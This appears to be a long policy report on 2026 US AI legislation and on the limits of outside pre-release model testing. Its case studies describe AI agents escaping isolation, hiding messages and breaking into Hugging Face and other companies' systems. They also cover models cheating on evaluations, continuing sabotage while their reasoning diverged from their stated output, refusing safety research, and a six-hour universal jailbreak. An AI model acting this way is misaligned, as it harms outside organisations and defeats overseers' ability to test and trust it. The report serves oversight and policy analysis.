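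The accord has become more specific since then. In October a government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). On 3 December the task force's chairs and the companies' leaders agreed deadlines for four of the accord's main goals. The companies are to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

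Auditors who work with a company continuously could examine training as well as the finished model, which testers with a 30-day window cannot do. Their influence will depend on what they can see, whether they are allowed to publish it and who can dismiss them. The accord is not binding, so a company that disliked its auditor's findings could presumably leave the accord. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments legally binding.

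### The bills before Congress

Congress had passed none of the main proposals by early December. Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act, S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model for testing at least 21 days before putting it on the market, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access*. This access would include the model's weights, and a company that failed to comply would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). The bill text from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) also covers any model that "could be modified" to perform well at tasks that seriously threaten national security or public safety. This would be useful for open-weight models, because a developer could not avoid the requirement by testing only the model as published.

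Warner's bill sets a minimum access period, which is shorter than the 30-day maximum in the order. The requirement would not give the NSA power to stop a release. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* that a single Republican objection blocked one of Warner's AI safety bills in the Senate around the start of October.

Senate leaders had been discussing a stronger measure. Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar considered a "duty of care" that would require companies to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). The government could also block some models, and companies could challenge its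 decisions in federal court. Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the main dispute was over who would run the tests. The draft would have overridden state AI laws. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by 29 September.

A duty of care would affect earlier stages of development than a testing period would, because it concerns how a company designs the model. It is also vague. Developers would learn what "reasonable steps" means from officials' guidance or from court decisions, which usually take years.

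Three later bills would each set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, judge the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is the only one with sponsors from both parties, Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. They published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. Under the bill, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before internal use as well as before release. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, describes the bill's emergency power as targeted, for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger".

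The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models under agreements with developers. The SAFE AI Act would also let it require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow or how many resources they put into developing them. CAISI could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The Act could restrict a training run before it begins, which is earlier than any other proposal here would intervene.

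| Proposal | Main duty before release | Power to stop a model | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure AI Act (Warner) | Give the NSA access at least 21 days ahead | None in the access rule, but daily fines for withholding access | Introduced |
| Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar talks | Design products to prevent catastrophic risks | Yes, with appeal to the courts | Stalled since September |
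| FRONTIER Act (Trahan) | Evaluation by independent organisations, with no binding federal safety standards | Yes | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Obtain approval for each advanced model | Yes, by withholding approval | Introduced |
| SAFE AI Act (Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer) | Meet federal standards, with government evaluators inside the company | Yes, including emergency orders | Discussion draft |
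| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu and others) | Keep the ability to shut the model down | Yes, by emergency shutdown order | Introduced |

The penalties differ greatly. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill* gives a maximum penalty of $20 million a day for a company that ignores a shutdown order. The July version of the FRONTIER Act had fines of up to $10 million per violation per day and criminal penalties for wilful violations, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). That version would have required the commerce secretary to justify an emergency order at an expedited hearing if a developer challenged it. It would also have stopped states from adding new duties concerning catastrophic risk. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three later bills now overrides stronger state laws.

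Bills that Congress has not passed will lapse when the current session ends in January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both houses, which makes hearings more likely, but Trump can still veto a bill.

### Who should have to prove what?

Laws that let an official block a dangerous model can differ in who must supply the evidence. When little is known about a model, its developer may release it if the government has to prove danger, but must wait if the developer has to prove safety. This matters most for new kinds of fault, where strong evidence on either side is unlikely because, as the Collingridge dilemma holds, a technology's effects are hard to predict before it is widely used.

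The case for putting the burden on developers is that they know their models best and profit from them, while the public bears much of the risk. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told the Senate in September that companies had not been fully open about incidents in which they lost control of unreleased models. The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits. Some developers agree with part of this. According to LeoDex's *Anthropic CEO Amodei proposes government authority to block risky AI models*, Dario Amodei proposed in June that outside auditors should test frontier models for dangerous abilities and that the government should be able to block any that fail, much as it can with medicines and aircraft.

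No developer can prove that a general-purpose model is safe, for the reasons Korzekwa gave. A law that demanded proof would either ban every frontier model or, more likely, lead officials to accept a weak test as proof. Requiring developers to show that the risk is acceptable avoids this problem, because they can do so partly with safeguards that would limit the damage if the tests were wrong. The EU's code lets each company decide what risk is acceptable, while the SAFE AI Act would have the government decide, which seems better for risks to people who are not the company's customers.

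The value of a mandatory test depends on the body that runs it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal under which CAISI must evaluate each model before release but cannot block it. If CAISI misses its deadline, the developer may go ahead, so an understaffed agency would let models through by default. The institute also questions the proposal's reliance on private assessors, most of whom do not exist yet. Because there are only about five frontier developers, government testers might be faster and more independent.

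### Would liability after harm be enough?

A government could instead let companies release what they like and hold them liable for any damage. Officials would then not have to foresee faults, and the people who understand the model best would make the design decisions.

Liability gives a company a reason to prevent harm only as far as the company expects to pay. Suppose that a safeguard reduces the probability of some harm by r, that the harm would cost H, that the company could pay at most A, and that victims have a chance q of winning in court. The safeguard is then worth:

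to society: r × H

to the company: r × q × (H or A, whichever is smaller)

In a hypothetical case, a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and the company responsible could pay only $100 billion. If a safeguard makes the catastrophe one percentage point less likely and victims have a 50% chance of winning in court, the safeguard is worth $10 billion to society but only $500 million to the company. If it costs $2 billion, it is well worth buying for the public, but the company has no financial reason to buy it. For a $10 billion harm and a 90% chance of winning in court, the same reduction in risk would be worth $100 million to society and $90 million to the company, so liability would work almost as well as a perfect rule.

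Liability therefore works well for many ordinary harms, such as bad financial advice or a faulty coding agent, but poorly for the permanent catastrophes that most of these bills address. Even for ordinary harms, victims can have little chance of winning if they cannot show which model was involved or that the company was careless. Disclosure rules help because a court can judge the company against its published framework and record of incidents.

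The two approaches also work together. The Institute for Security and Technology treats liability for severe harm as a backstop that reinforces the other duties, and opposes a blanket exemption for companies that have followed the rules. An exemption would encourage compliance, but it would also give developers less reason to keep looking for faults after passing the official tests. The SAFE AI Act combines the two approaches, since it would also hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people.

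### The case against prior approval

Giving officials a veto also creates dangers. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that a government able to block a company's revenue can extract concessions. An administration might ask for evidence about hacking at first and later ask what a model says about politics. The institute compares this with China, where the government decides which AI products people can use and what those products may say. The secrecy of the American process in 2026 makes this a practical concern, although there is no public evidence that officials have demanded political changes to a model.

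American law may limit a government's power to veto a release. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of ways to restrict dangerous AI, classifies restrictions on publishing open models or offering access to hosted ones as administrative prior restraint, in which the government stops speech before it happens. US courts treat prior restraints with great suspicion. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, which would leave the government more room to control weights than research papers.

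Prior approval also delays release. RANE, a risk analysis firm, warns that limits on release and export could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors sell their own models abroad. A delay also keeps the model from defenders who want to find software flaws before attackers do. This harm is smaller if trusted defenders get the model first, which both Executive Order 14409 and the developers' own programmes allow.

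Most of these objections concern how officials use a veto, and a law could answer many of them. The Atlantic Council proposes that the Commerce Department publish the criteria for restricting a model and that Congress then write them into law. The government would also need a written finding of broad, ongoing harm before issuing an emergency order. Congressional committees would receive the finding within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless the government produced new evidence. CAISI would assess the model, and the export-control office would enforce any restriction. These proposals concern models already in use, but public criteria and a right of appeal would be just as valuable before release.

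The Atlantic Council also points out that enforcement can undermine testing, because companies may stop volunteering information that could lead to a ban. Voluntary schemes are especially vulnerable to this, and the export controls on Fable 5 came when the government was about to ask developers for their most sensitive models. Compulsory access would solve part of the problem, but officials would still depend on companies to report faults that government tests had missed.

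The objection that requirements are too burdensome is strongest for ordinary models and weakest for the few that could cause permanent harm. Requiring a licence for every new model would delay many harmless products and occupy the few people able to test them. A rarely used emergency power, with public criteria and quick court review, would cause much less delay, but it would also catch fewer dangers because officials would have to recognise them without routine examinations.

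### Rules that age

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem to be that lawmaking is slow compared with the pace of AI. The commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would apply from about July 2028. The AI Futures Project's forecasters expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, so the rules on automated research might not take effect until after that AI had arrived.

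A definition can also go out of date. The EU and California identify frontier models by the amount of computing used in training, which a developer can calculate in advance. But researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same amount of computing, so future models below the threshold may be as dangerous as the ones lawmakers meant to cover. Warner's bill avoids this problem by defining models by what they can do, but a developer may then not know whether the law applies until it has trained and tested the model.

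California lets its technology department advise the legislature on changing which companies the law covers, but the coverage changes only if the legislature acts. Executive Order 14409 is more flexible, since the NSA can revise its threshold whenever models improve, but a later president could cancel the whole scheme with a signature. The SAFE AI Act would put the permanent duties and the right of appeal in a statute and leave the technical standards to an agency. An agency can update a test in weeks if it has enough skilled staff, but CAISI, which would do much of this work, is underfunded and has no confirmed director, according to the Atlantic Council.

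## What do outside tests before release find, and what do they miss?

The EU's code requires independent evaluators to take part in most assessments, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies. Both rely on outside testing before release, which is still new. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing unreleased models only in the winter of 2023–24, and companies still largely decide who may test a model, when testing may start and what testers may see.

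### How an outside test runs

Several groups may test the same model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, a model from spring 2026, lists hacking tests by the firm Irregular, AISI and AISI's American counterpart, CAISI. Apollo Research also tested whether the model would sandbag, or deliberately perform badly.

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, says outsiders can check a developer's own tests, apply their own methods, or supply expertise the company lacks, for example in biology. The forum recommends giving them only the information they need. It also acknowledges that few organisations can do this work, and that their results are hard to compare because the field has no technical standards.

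In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model. OpenAI gave METR's staff remote access to the final version and to a version without guardrails, and let them read the model's raw reasoning. It also provided a guide to running the model in Codex and answers to a questionnaire about risk. Testers do not always see this much. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of four models in which AISI's staff had the full reasoning of Anthropic's three models but not of OpenAI's GPT-5.

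Outside testers may get only days of access. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of Astra. The assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* ran for a month and covered the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, but it concerned the companies' own use of AI and was not tied to any particular release.

The developer may also control what the public learns. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol. METR understood that they were checking only for confidential information, and changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion that depended on private information, so METR warns readers not to treat the exercise as formal oversight.

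Developers don't normally have to act on what outside testers find, though a law or the company's own safety framework may require a response. Testers can usually only report a fault and hope the developer fixes it.

### A safeguard that lasted six hours

AISI's test of GPT-5.5 found a weakness that led OpenAI to change the model's safeguards. AISI's experts took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that defeats its safeguards whatever the request. It worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including those in which the model acted as an agent over many steps. OpenAI then updated its safety system several times, according to The Decoder. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* explains that a configuration issue prevented AISI from checking the final version. The test therefore did not show whether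 the final safeguards were effective.

AISI also measured how much the model had learned about hacking, which a test this late could hardly have changed. One test, "The Last Ones", simulates a 32-step attack on a network of about 20 computers, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed the attack in two of ten attempts and Claude Mythos Preview in three, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. On separate expert-level tasks, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time, Mythos Preview 68.6% and GPT-5.4 52.4%.

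Two successes in ten attempts is practically the same result as three in ten. The simulated networks also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so GPT-5.5 might do much worse against a well-guarded company.

### One model, three measurements

METR usually summarises a model's ability as a time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would take. GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using prohibited strategies. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic software.

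| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure |

The way METR scores cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries ten tasks that would each take a person a week. It solves four honestly, cheats on five and fails one. Its success rate is 40% if METR counts cheating as failure, 80% if METR discards those attempts and 90% if METR counts cheating as success. Its time horizon is less than a week under the first rule and more than a week under the other two.

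METR considers none of its three estimates robust, but it still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR based this conclusion partly on the long-term trend in AI progress and partly on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the outside test was less independent than it might appear.

OpenAI had seen related problems itself, and its system card reports that GPT-5.6 has a greater tendency than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what the user intended. Neither organisation's findings kept the model off the market for long. METR published its findings on 26 June, when only selected partners had access, and OpenAI released the model widely 13 days later.

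### Would a model sabotage safety research?

Souly and colleagues used a simulation to look for an early form of the danger Ord described, in which a scheming model corrupts its successors. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the human user and invented the output of every software tool, while the model under test worked as a research assistant at an AI company. If the model refused a task or said the situation looked artificial, Sonnet 4.5 could rewind the conversation and try another approach.

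Outside testers found no sabotage by any of the four models, but Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, such as work that would reduce a model's autonomy.

AISI published these results in November 2025. By April 2026, refusals had almost disappeared in pre-release versions of Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, according to AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*. Anthropic had its own reasons to reduce refusals, which obstructed its researchers, but the earlier finding may have influenced how it trained the later models. If so, the test had more effect on those models than on the one tested.

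The April tests used 297 scenarios and again found no spontaneous sabotage. In a harder test, AISI gave each model the record of a task in which another model had already begun to sabotage the work. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. When Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% to 8% for the two 4.6 models. For example, it thought about sabotage but presented the work as harmless. AISI does not know what causes the difference between the models. It also cautions that models may rarely meet such a situation in real use, so these figures are much weaker evidence of danger than spontaneous sabotage would be.

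### Too little time

Some faults take longer to appear than a test lasts. Before letting Mythos Preview work widely as an agent inside the company, Anthropic held a 24-hour review of its alignment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* points out that the most worrying behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. Long tasks on a live network had been hard to test in 24 hours. If a developer's own staff had this problem, outsiders with a few days and less access will almost certainly have it too.

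Running many copies of a model at once saves some time, but testers still have to build realistic scenarios, read what the agents did and rerun any test with odd results. They also need time to check whether fixes work, which AISI could not do with GPT-5.5.

Developers can partly compensate with computing power. OpenAI used more than 700,000 GPU-hours, about 80 years on a single processor, to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. Few outside groups could afford that. But AISI's six hours with GPT-5.5 suggest that a skilled attacker's ideas can substitute for a great deal of computing, so human and automated searches work best together.

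### Abilities that testers fail to draw out

A model that completes a task in a test has shown that it can do that task. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might have succeeded with better instructions, better tools or more attempts. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance "elicitation".

Limits on computing power are one common reason tests underestimate what a model can do. Most tests cap how much of it an agent may use, to control costs. In mid-2026, AISI showed that raising the caps changes a model's measured ability, the difficulty of the tasks it can solve, and how fast the most capable models seem to be improving. A government whose danger threshold relies on tests with a low cap could therefore miss a model that has already crossed the threshold.

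Safeguards can also hide a model's abilities. If a model refuses to attempt an attack, testers learn little about whether it could carry one out, so METR and AISI ask for versions without some of the usual restrictions. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, would be harder to deal with because the model would appear to be trying.

AISI reported in July that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Counting a cheat as a success may overstate a model's skill, but counting it as a failure may understate it, because the model might have been able to solve the task without the shortcut.

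### Models that recognise a test

Longer tests and larger budgets do not help if a model behaves well only when it thinks somebody is testing it. Suppose that a model misbehaves at rate r when a situation seems real, never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and recognises a share s of the tests. Then:

measured rate of misbehaviour = r × (1 − s)

If the model recognises 43% of tests, the measured rate of unsafe behaviour is a little over half the true rate, which is a tolerable error for most purposes. If it recognises 99%, the measured rate is only a hundredth of the true rate.

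AI models sometimes mention during a test that they may be being tested. Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being under an alignment test in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5, according to Forkast. Souly and colleagues found that the pre-release Opus 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 12.7% of cases without reasoning and 17.1% with it, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Sonnet 4.5.

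These percentages count only suspicions that a model states, so a decline might mean that newer models notice less or that they say less. However, in April 2026, all the models AISI tested could reliably distinguish its sabotage scenarios from real use when prompted.

Better simulations solve part of the problem. Souly and colleagues copied the tools of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, so closely that models struggled to tell simulated work on ordinary coding tasks from real work. Opus 4.5 did best, with 62% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. But the sabotage scenarios still looked like tests because the tasks were suspicious, such as an assignment to weaken the self-preservation of the model's own successor.

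Souly and colleagues argue that a model's behaviour in a test may still be representative despite this kind of suspicion, if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in real use. Clues that exist only in the test can make its behaviour unrepresentative. In another AISI experiment in April 2026, an AI agent inside a closed test system worked out the institute's name, inferred the identity of a human operator and reconstructed part of the institute's research history, despite initial countermeasures.

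METR was partly reassured by GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment, because the misbehaviour was obvious and OpenAI had detected and reported it. METR might worry more about a future model that showed far less misbehaviour, since that model could have learned to evade detection. METR thinks a traditional test before release can't settle whether a model has done so, because outsiders would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

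A model that has learned to expect tests may also make the opposite mistake and treat real people as part of a test. In July 2026, AISI was testing Mythos 5, which some customers already had, with open internet access and some safety filters off (AISI's *Incident Report*). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In one run, it judged that the website it was using was probably real but apparently still concluded that the developers it met there were part of the exercise (iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*).

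Newer models behaved better when Anthropic and AISI investigated the incident. The two disagree about whether this was because the models were trained better or because they recognised the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). A tester with three days has little chance of settling a question on which the developer and a well-equipped government institute disagree. AISI no longer allows open internet access as standard in its hacking tests, which protects the public but may make the tests easier to recognise.

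The results for Astra show why one clean test is not enough. The model never failed OpenAI's test of whether it would get around a block in Codex. On 9 September, six days after release, OpenAI added a note to the system card that the lack of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. On 28 September, AISI reported that in its simulations Astra made unauthorised attacks on software that other people depend on more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be correct.

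### Faults that appear only among millions of users

Even a test that models could not distinguish from real use would miss rare faults. If AISI's 297 scenarios had been independent trials, finding no sabotage would rule out only rates above about 1%, with 95% confidence. If a harmful answer occurs once in 100,000 conversations, a tester who holds 1,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of seeing one, and would need to hold about 300,000 for a 95% chance. A service with 100 million conversations a day would produce about 1,000 such answers daily.

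OpenAI partly closes this gap by testing new models on prompts that resemble its real traffic. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI used such prompts, with information that identified users removed, to estimate how often the model would produce prohibited content. This works well for finding faults in familiar kinds of conversation. It cannot show how people will use abilities that earlier models lacked, or how months of conversation will affect them, as when users became emotionally dependent on GPT-4o.

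The public also includes more attackers than any company can hire. The Frontier Model Forum accepts that people may discover the most dangerous ways around safeguards only after release.

Testing each model alone cannot reveal problems that involve no single bad answer. Goemans and colleagues give the example of agents trading in the same financial market, where one agent's reaction can set off the next. They also warn that if most people rely on one or two models, a subtle flaw in one will appear everywhere at once. Researchers could simulate many agents together, but they would have to guess how customers will connect them.

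### Non-model gains

A test result can also be accurate at first and wrong a few months later, even if nobody has changed the model's weights. Goemans and colleagues attribute this to "non-model gains", which are improvements that come from something other than pretraining or standard post-training. They describe three main types.

| Type | What somebody adds | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Inference gain | More computing while the model works on a task | DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several well-known benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens |
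| Systems gain | Tools, surrounding software, teams of agents or fine-tuning for a narrow purpose | Google's Big Sleep, a model with a code browser and a debugger, became the first such agent to discover a previously unknown software flaw |
| Asset gain | Restricted data, expertise or equipment | A government could give a model its secret records of software flaws |

If GPT-5.5's true success rate on "The Last Ones" is 20% and each attempt is independent, someone who can pay for the computing to make ten attempts has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real defenders might notice the failed attempts, but reporting only the 20% rate would understate the danger from a patient attacker.

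Improvements in the tools built around a model are particularly hard to anticipate. Building a better system around a model costs far less than pretraining, so many more people can try it, and anyone can copy a successful design once it is published. Developers try to guess what customers will build, but they have only weeks and a limited staff, while customers can keep building for as long as the model stays in use. In the autumn of 2025, a Chinese state-sponsored group built a complex system on Claude Code and used it for hacking.

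Goemans and colleagues consider the objection that the model still matters most. Big Sleep and other impressive systems used models at or near the frontier, and no amount of software would have made GPT-2 a capable hacker. They reply that improvements outside the model let more people achieve something dangerous, even if they don't raise the limit of what is possible. Their reply seems right, and it weakens tests before release, but the tests are still useful. A test still gives a minimum for what the model can do, and a model that fails badly even with generous tools and computing is probably a less urgent concern than one that nearly succeeds.

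Goemans and colleagues also suggest a better goal for testers, which is to estimate what somebody with a given budget could get from the model in a given time, instead of looking for an absolute limit. They want developers to repeat tests after release whenever a new technique appears, and to forecast improvements in the meantime. They also want companies that build unusually powerful systems on other people's models to take some responsibility for testing those systems. Nine of the eleven researchers work at Google DeepMind, which would benefit if others shared the testing, but the proposal is reasonable for systems that are much more capable than the model inside them.

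Open-weight models cannot be recalled, so tests after release can only warn people, and tests before release matter more. But the review process that the Trump administration was finalising in August applies only to closed models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026). Open-weight models are also catching up with closed ones. AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. So a dangerous ability that testers find in a closed model may be available to anyone within half a year, and extra computing power could shorten that time.

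### The dispute over British access

Britain's AISI tests American models because the companies allow it, and the US government once firmly supported its access. In April 2024, AISI and its American counterpart agreed to test advanced models jointly and share access, and later that year both examined OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release. The US expanded its own testing in May 2026, announcing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI and updated ones with Anthropic and OpenAI (Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026)). As late as July, the two institutes published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3.

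In early September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving AISI access to it. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026). Anthropic said that only a set of US organisations had access and that it was working with the US government to include foreign partners as soon as possible.

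On 22 September, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until US agencies had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed Politico's report. A senior US official told Politico that the administration made the request "because they're American companies" and because it wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners.

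The security argument has some merit, because a new model may find serious flaws in government systems, and officials would want to repair them before more people could use the model. But the request also had a drawback for Americans. AISI had broken GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours, and a fault like that endangers people in the US as much as in Britain. American agencies might find the same faults on their own, but separate teams using different methods are more likely to.

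The White House formally asked only that US agencies test models first. But when companies release models every few weeks, this can leave US agencies as the only ones to test a model before release. If they used the full 30 days allowed by the June executive order and the company launched the model soon afterwards, British testers would have almost no time to test it beforehand.

On 11 October, 17 days after Politico's story, the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision and developers could again share unreleased models with AISI (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026)). Reuters saw the reversal as a sign of a softer attitude to international safety work.

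The companies could legally have refused the original request. But three months earlier, US export controls had led Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, so refusing would have been clearly risky. AISI's skill and funding did not affect whether it could see the models. A British law requiring access would strengthen the institute's position, though a company facing conflicting demands from two governments might release its models later in Britain, or not at all.

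## What if the harm comes before release?

The dispute over British access was about who may test a model in the last weeks before release. By then the developer has trained and tested the model and has often started using it, and it may already have done harm.

### METR's argument

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, criticises safety frameworks that focus on testing before release. Like Korzekwa, METR argues that such tests suit ordinary products better than AI, because a powerful model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Someone may steal its weights. Employees may misuse the model, or a few of them may secretly decide how to use a very powerful system. The model may also disobey instructions during training or internal use, for example by sabotaging research or copying its weights to computers outside the company's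 control.

A company can end the risks of internal use by stopping that use. Theft is harder to deal with, because the weights are worth stealing as long as they exist, even if nobody is running the model. Security therefore has to be ready before training produces anything valuable. METR points out that researchers handling dangerous pathogens and developers of nuclear technology must take strong security measures long before deployment.

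METR recommends that companies test for dangerous abilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also recommends that they forecast what their next model will be able to do, and avoid building one their safeguards could not handle. It wants them to secure the weights of existing models before developing more powerful ones, and to monitor how models behave inside the company. It also calls on companies to publish their rules for deciding when to scale up, disclose dangerous abilities even in unreleased models, and protect whistleblowers much better. METR accepts that some secrecy helps security, and that companies still need tests before release to keep customers from using models for crime.

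The essay gives no example of a model harming outsiders before release. METR's industry-wide assessment of February and March 2026 provided evidence that this could happen. METR concluded that AI agents inside the four participating companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it hard to shut down. According to The Decoder, the assessment recorded 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR published it in May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

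### What happened at OpenAI

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the break-in to an internal research model that the company did not intend to release. OpenAI had begun testing the model on 7 May, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In July, OpenAI was using a set of tasks called ExploitGym to measure how well the model could hack, partly to decide what safeguards released models would need. The model ran with fewer safeguards than the models available to customers. GPT-5.6 Sol, which had gone on general release only days earlier, played a smaller part.

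OpenAI intended most of the agents to work separately and offline, but they found ways to leave one another messages and reach the internet. Starting on 10 July, they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, to look for help with their tasks. Many already had the correct answer but kept going because they believed the grader would also check how they had found it, though OpenAI's version did not.

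The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, as Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports. They also read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems. OpenAI later disclosed that the agents had got into accounts on four other services, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says rogue AI agent attack hit other companies* (2026). The company says the events did not affect its customers' data.

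Hugging Face publicly reported an intrusion on 16 July. A security alert at OpenAI led staff to the agents' activity on 19 July, and they connected it to the intrusion the next day. They could have acted much sooner, because an internal team had seen an agent using the improvised message board and going online without permission in late May, about six weeks before the break-in. The managers who dealt with a related outage in early July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

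OpenAI halted reinforcement learning, tightened isolation and quarantined the research model's weights. It now monitors the written reasoning of every model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

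### What happened at Anthropic

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered other organisations' systems, and the company reported a fourth in September. In all four, Anthropic was testing a model's hacking ability in environments built by the firm Irregular. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

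| Model | Release status | What the model affected | What it did about signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Unreleased | An outside system's settings and one person's private information | Took the system to be part of the exercise |
| Opus 4.7 | Under test before release, later on sale | One company's credentials and several hundred rows of its data | Recognised a real company and carried on |
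| Mythos 5 | Under test before release, later available to selected customers | 15 systems that ran its harmful software, and a security company's infrastructure | Decided that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Not meant for general release | One company's online application | Eventually stopped |

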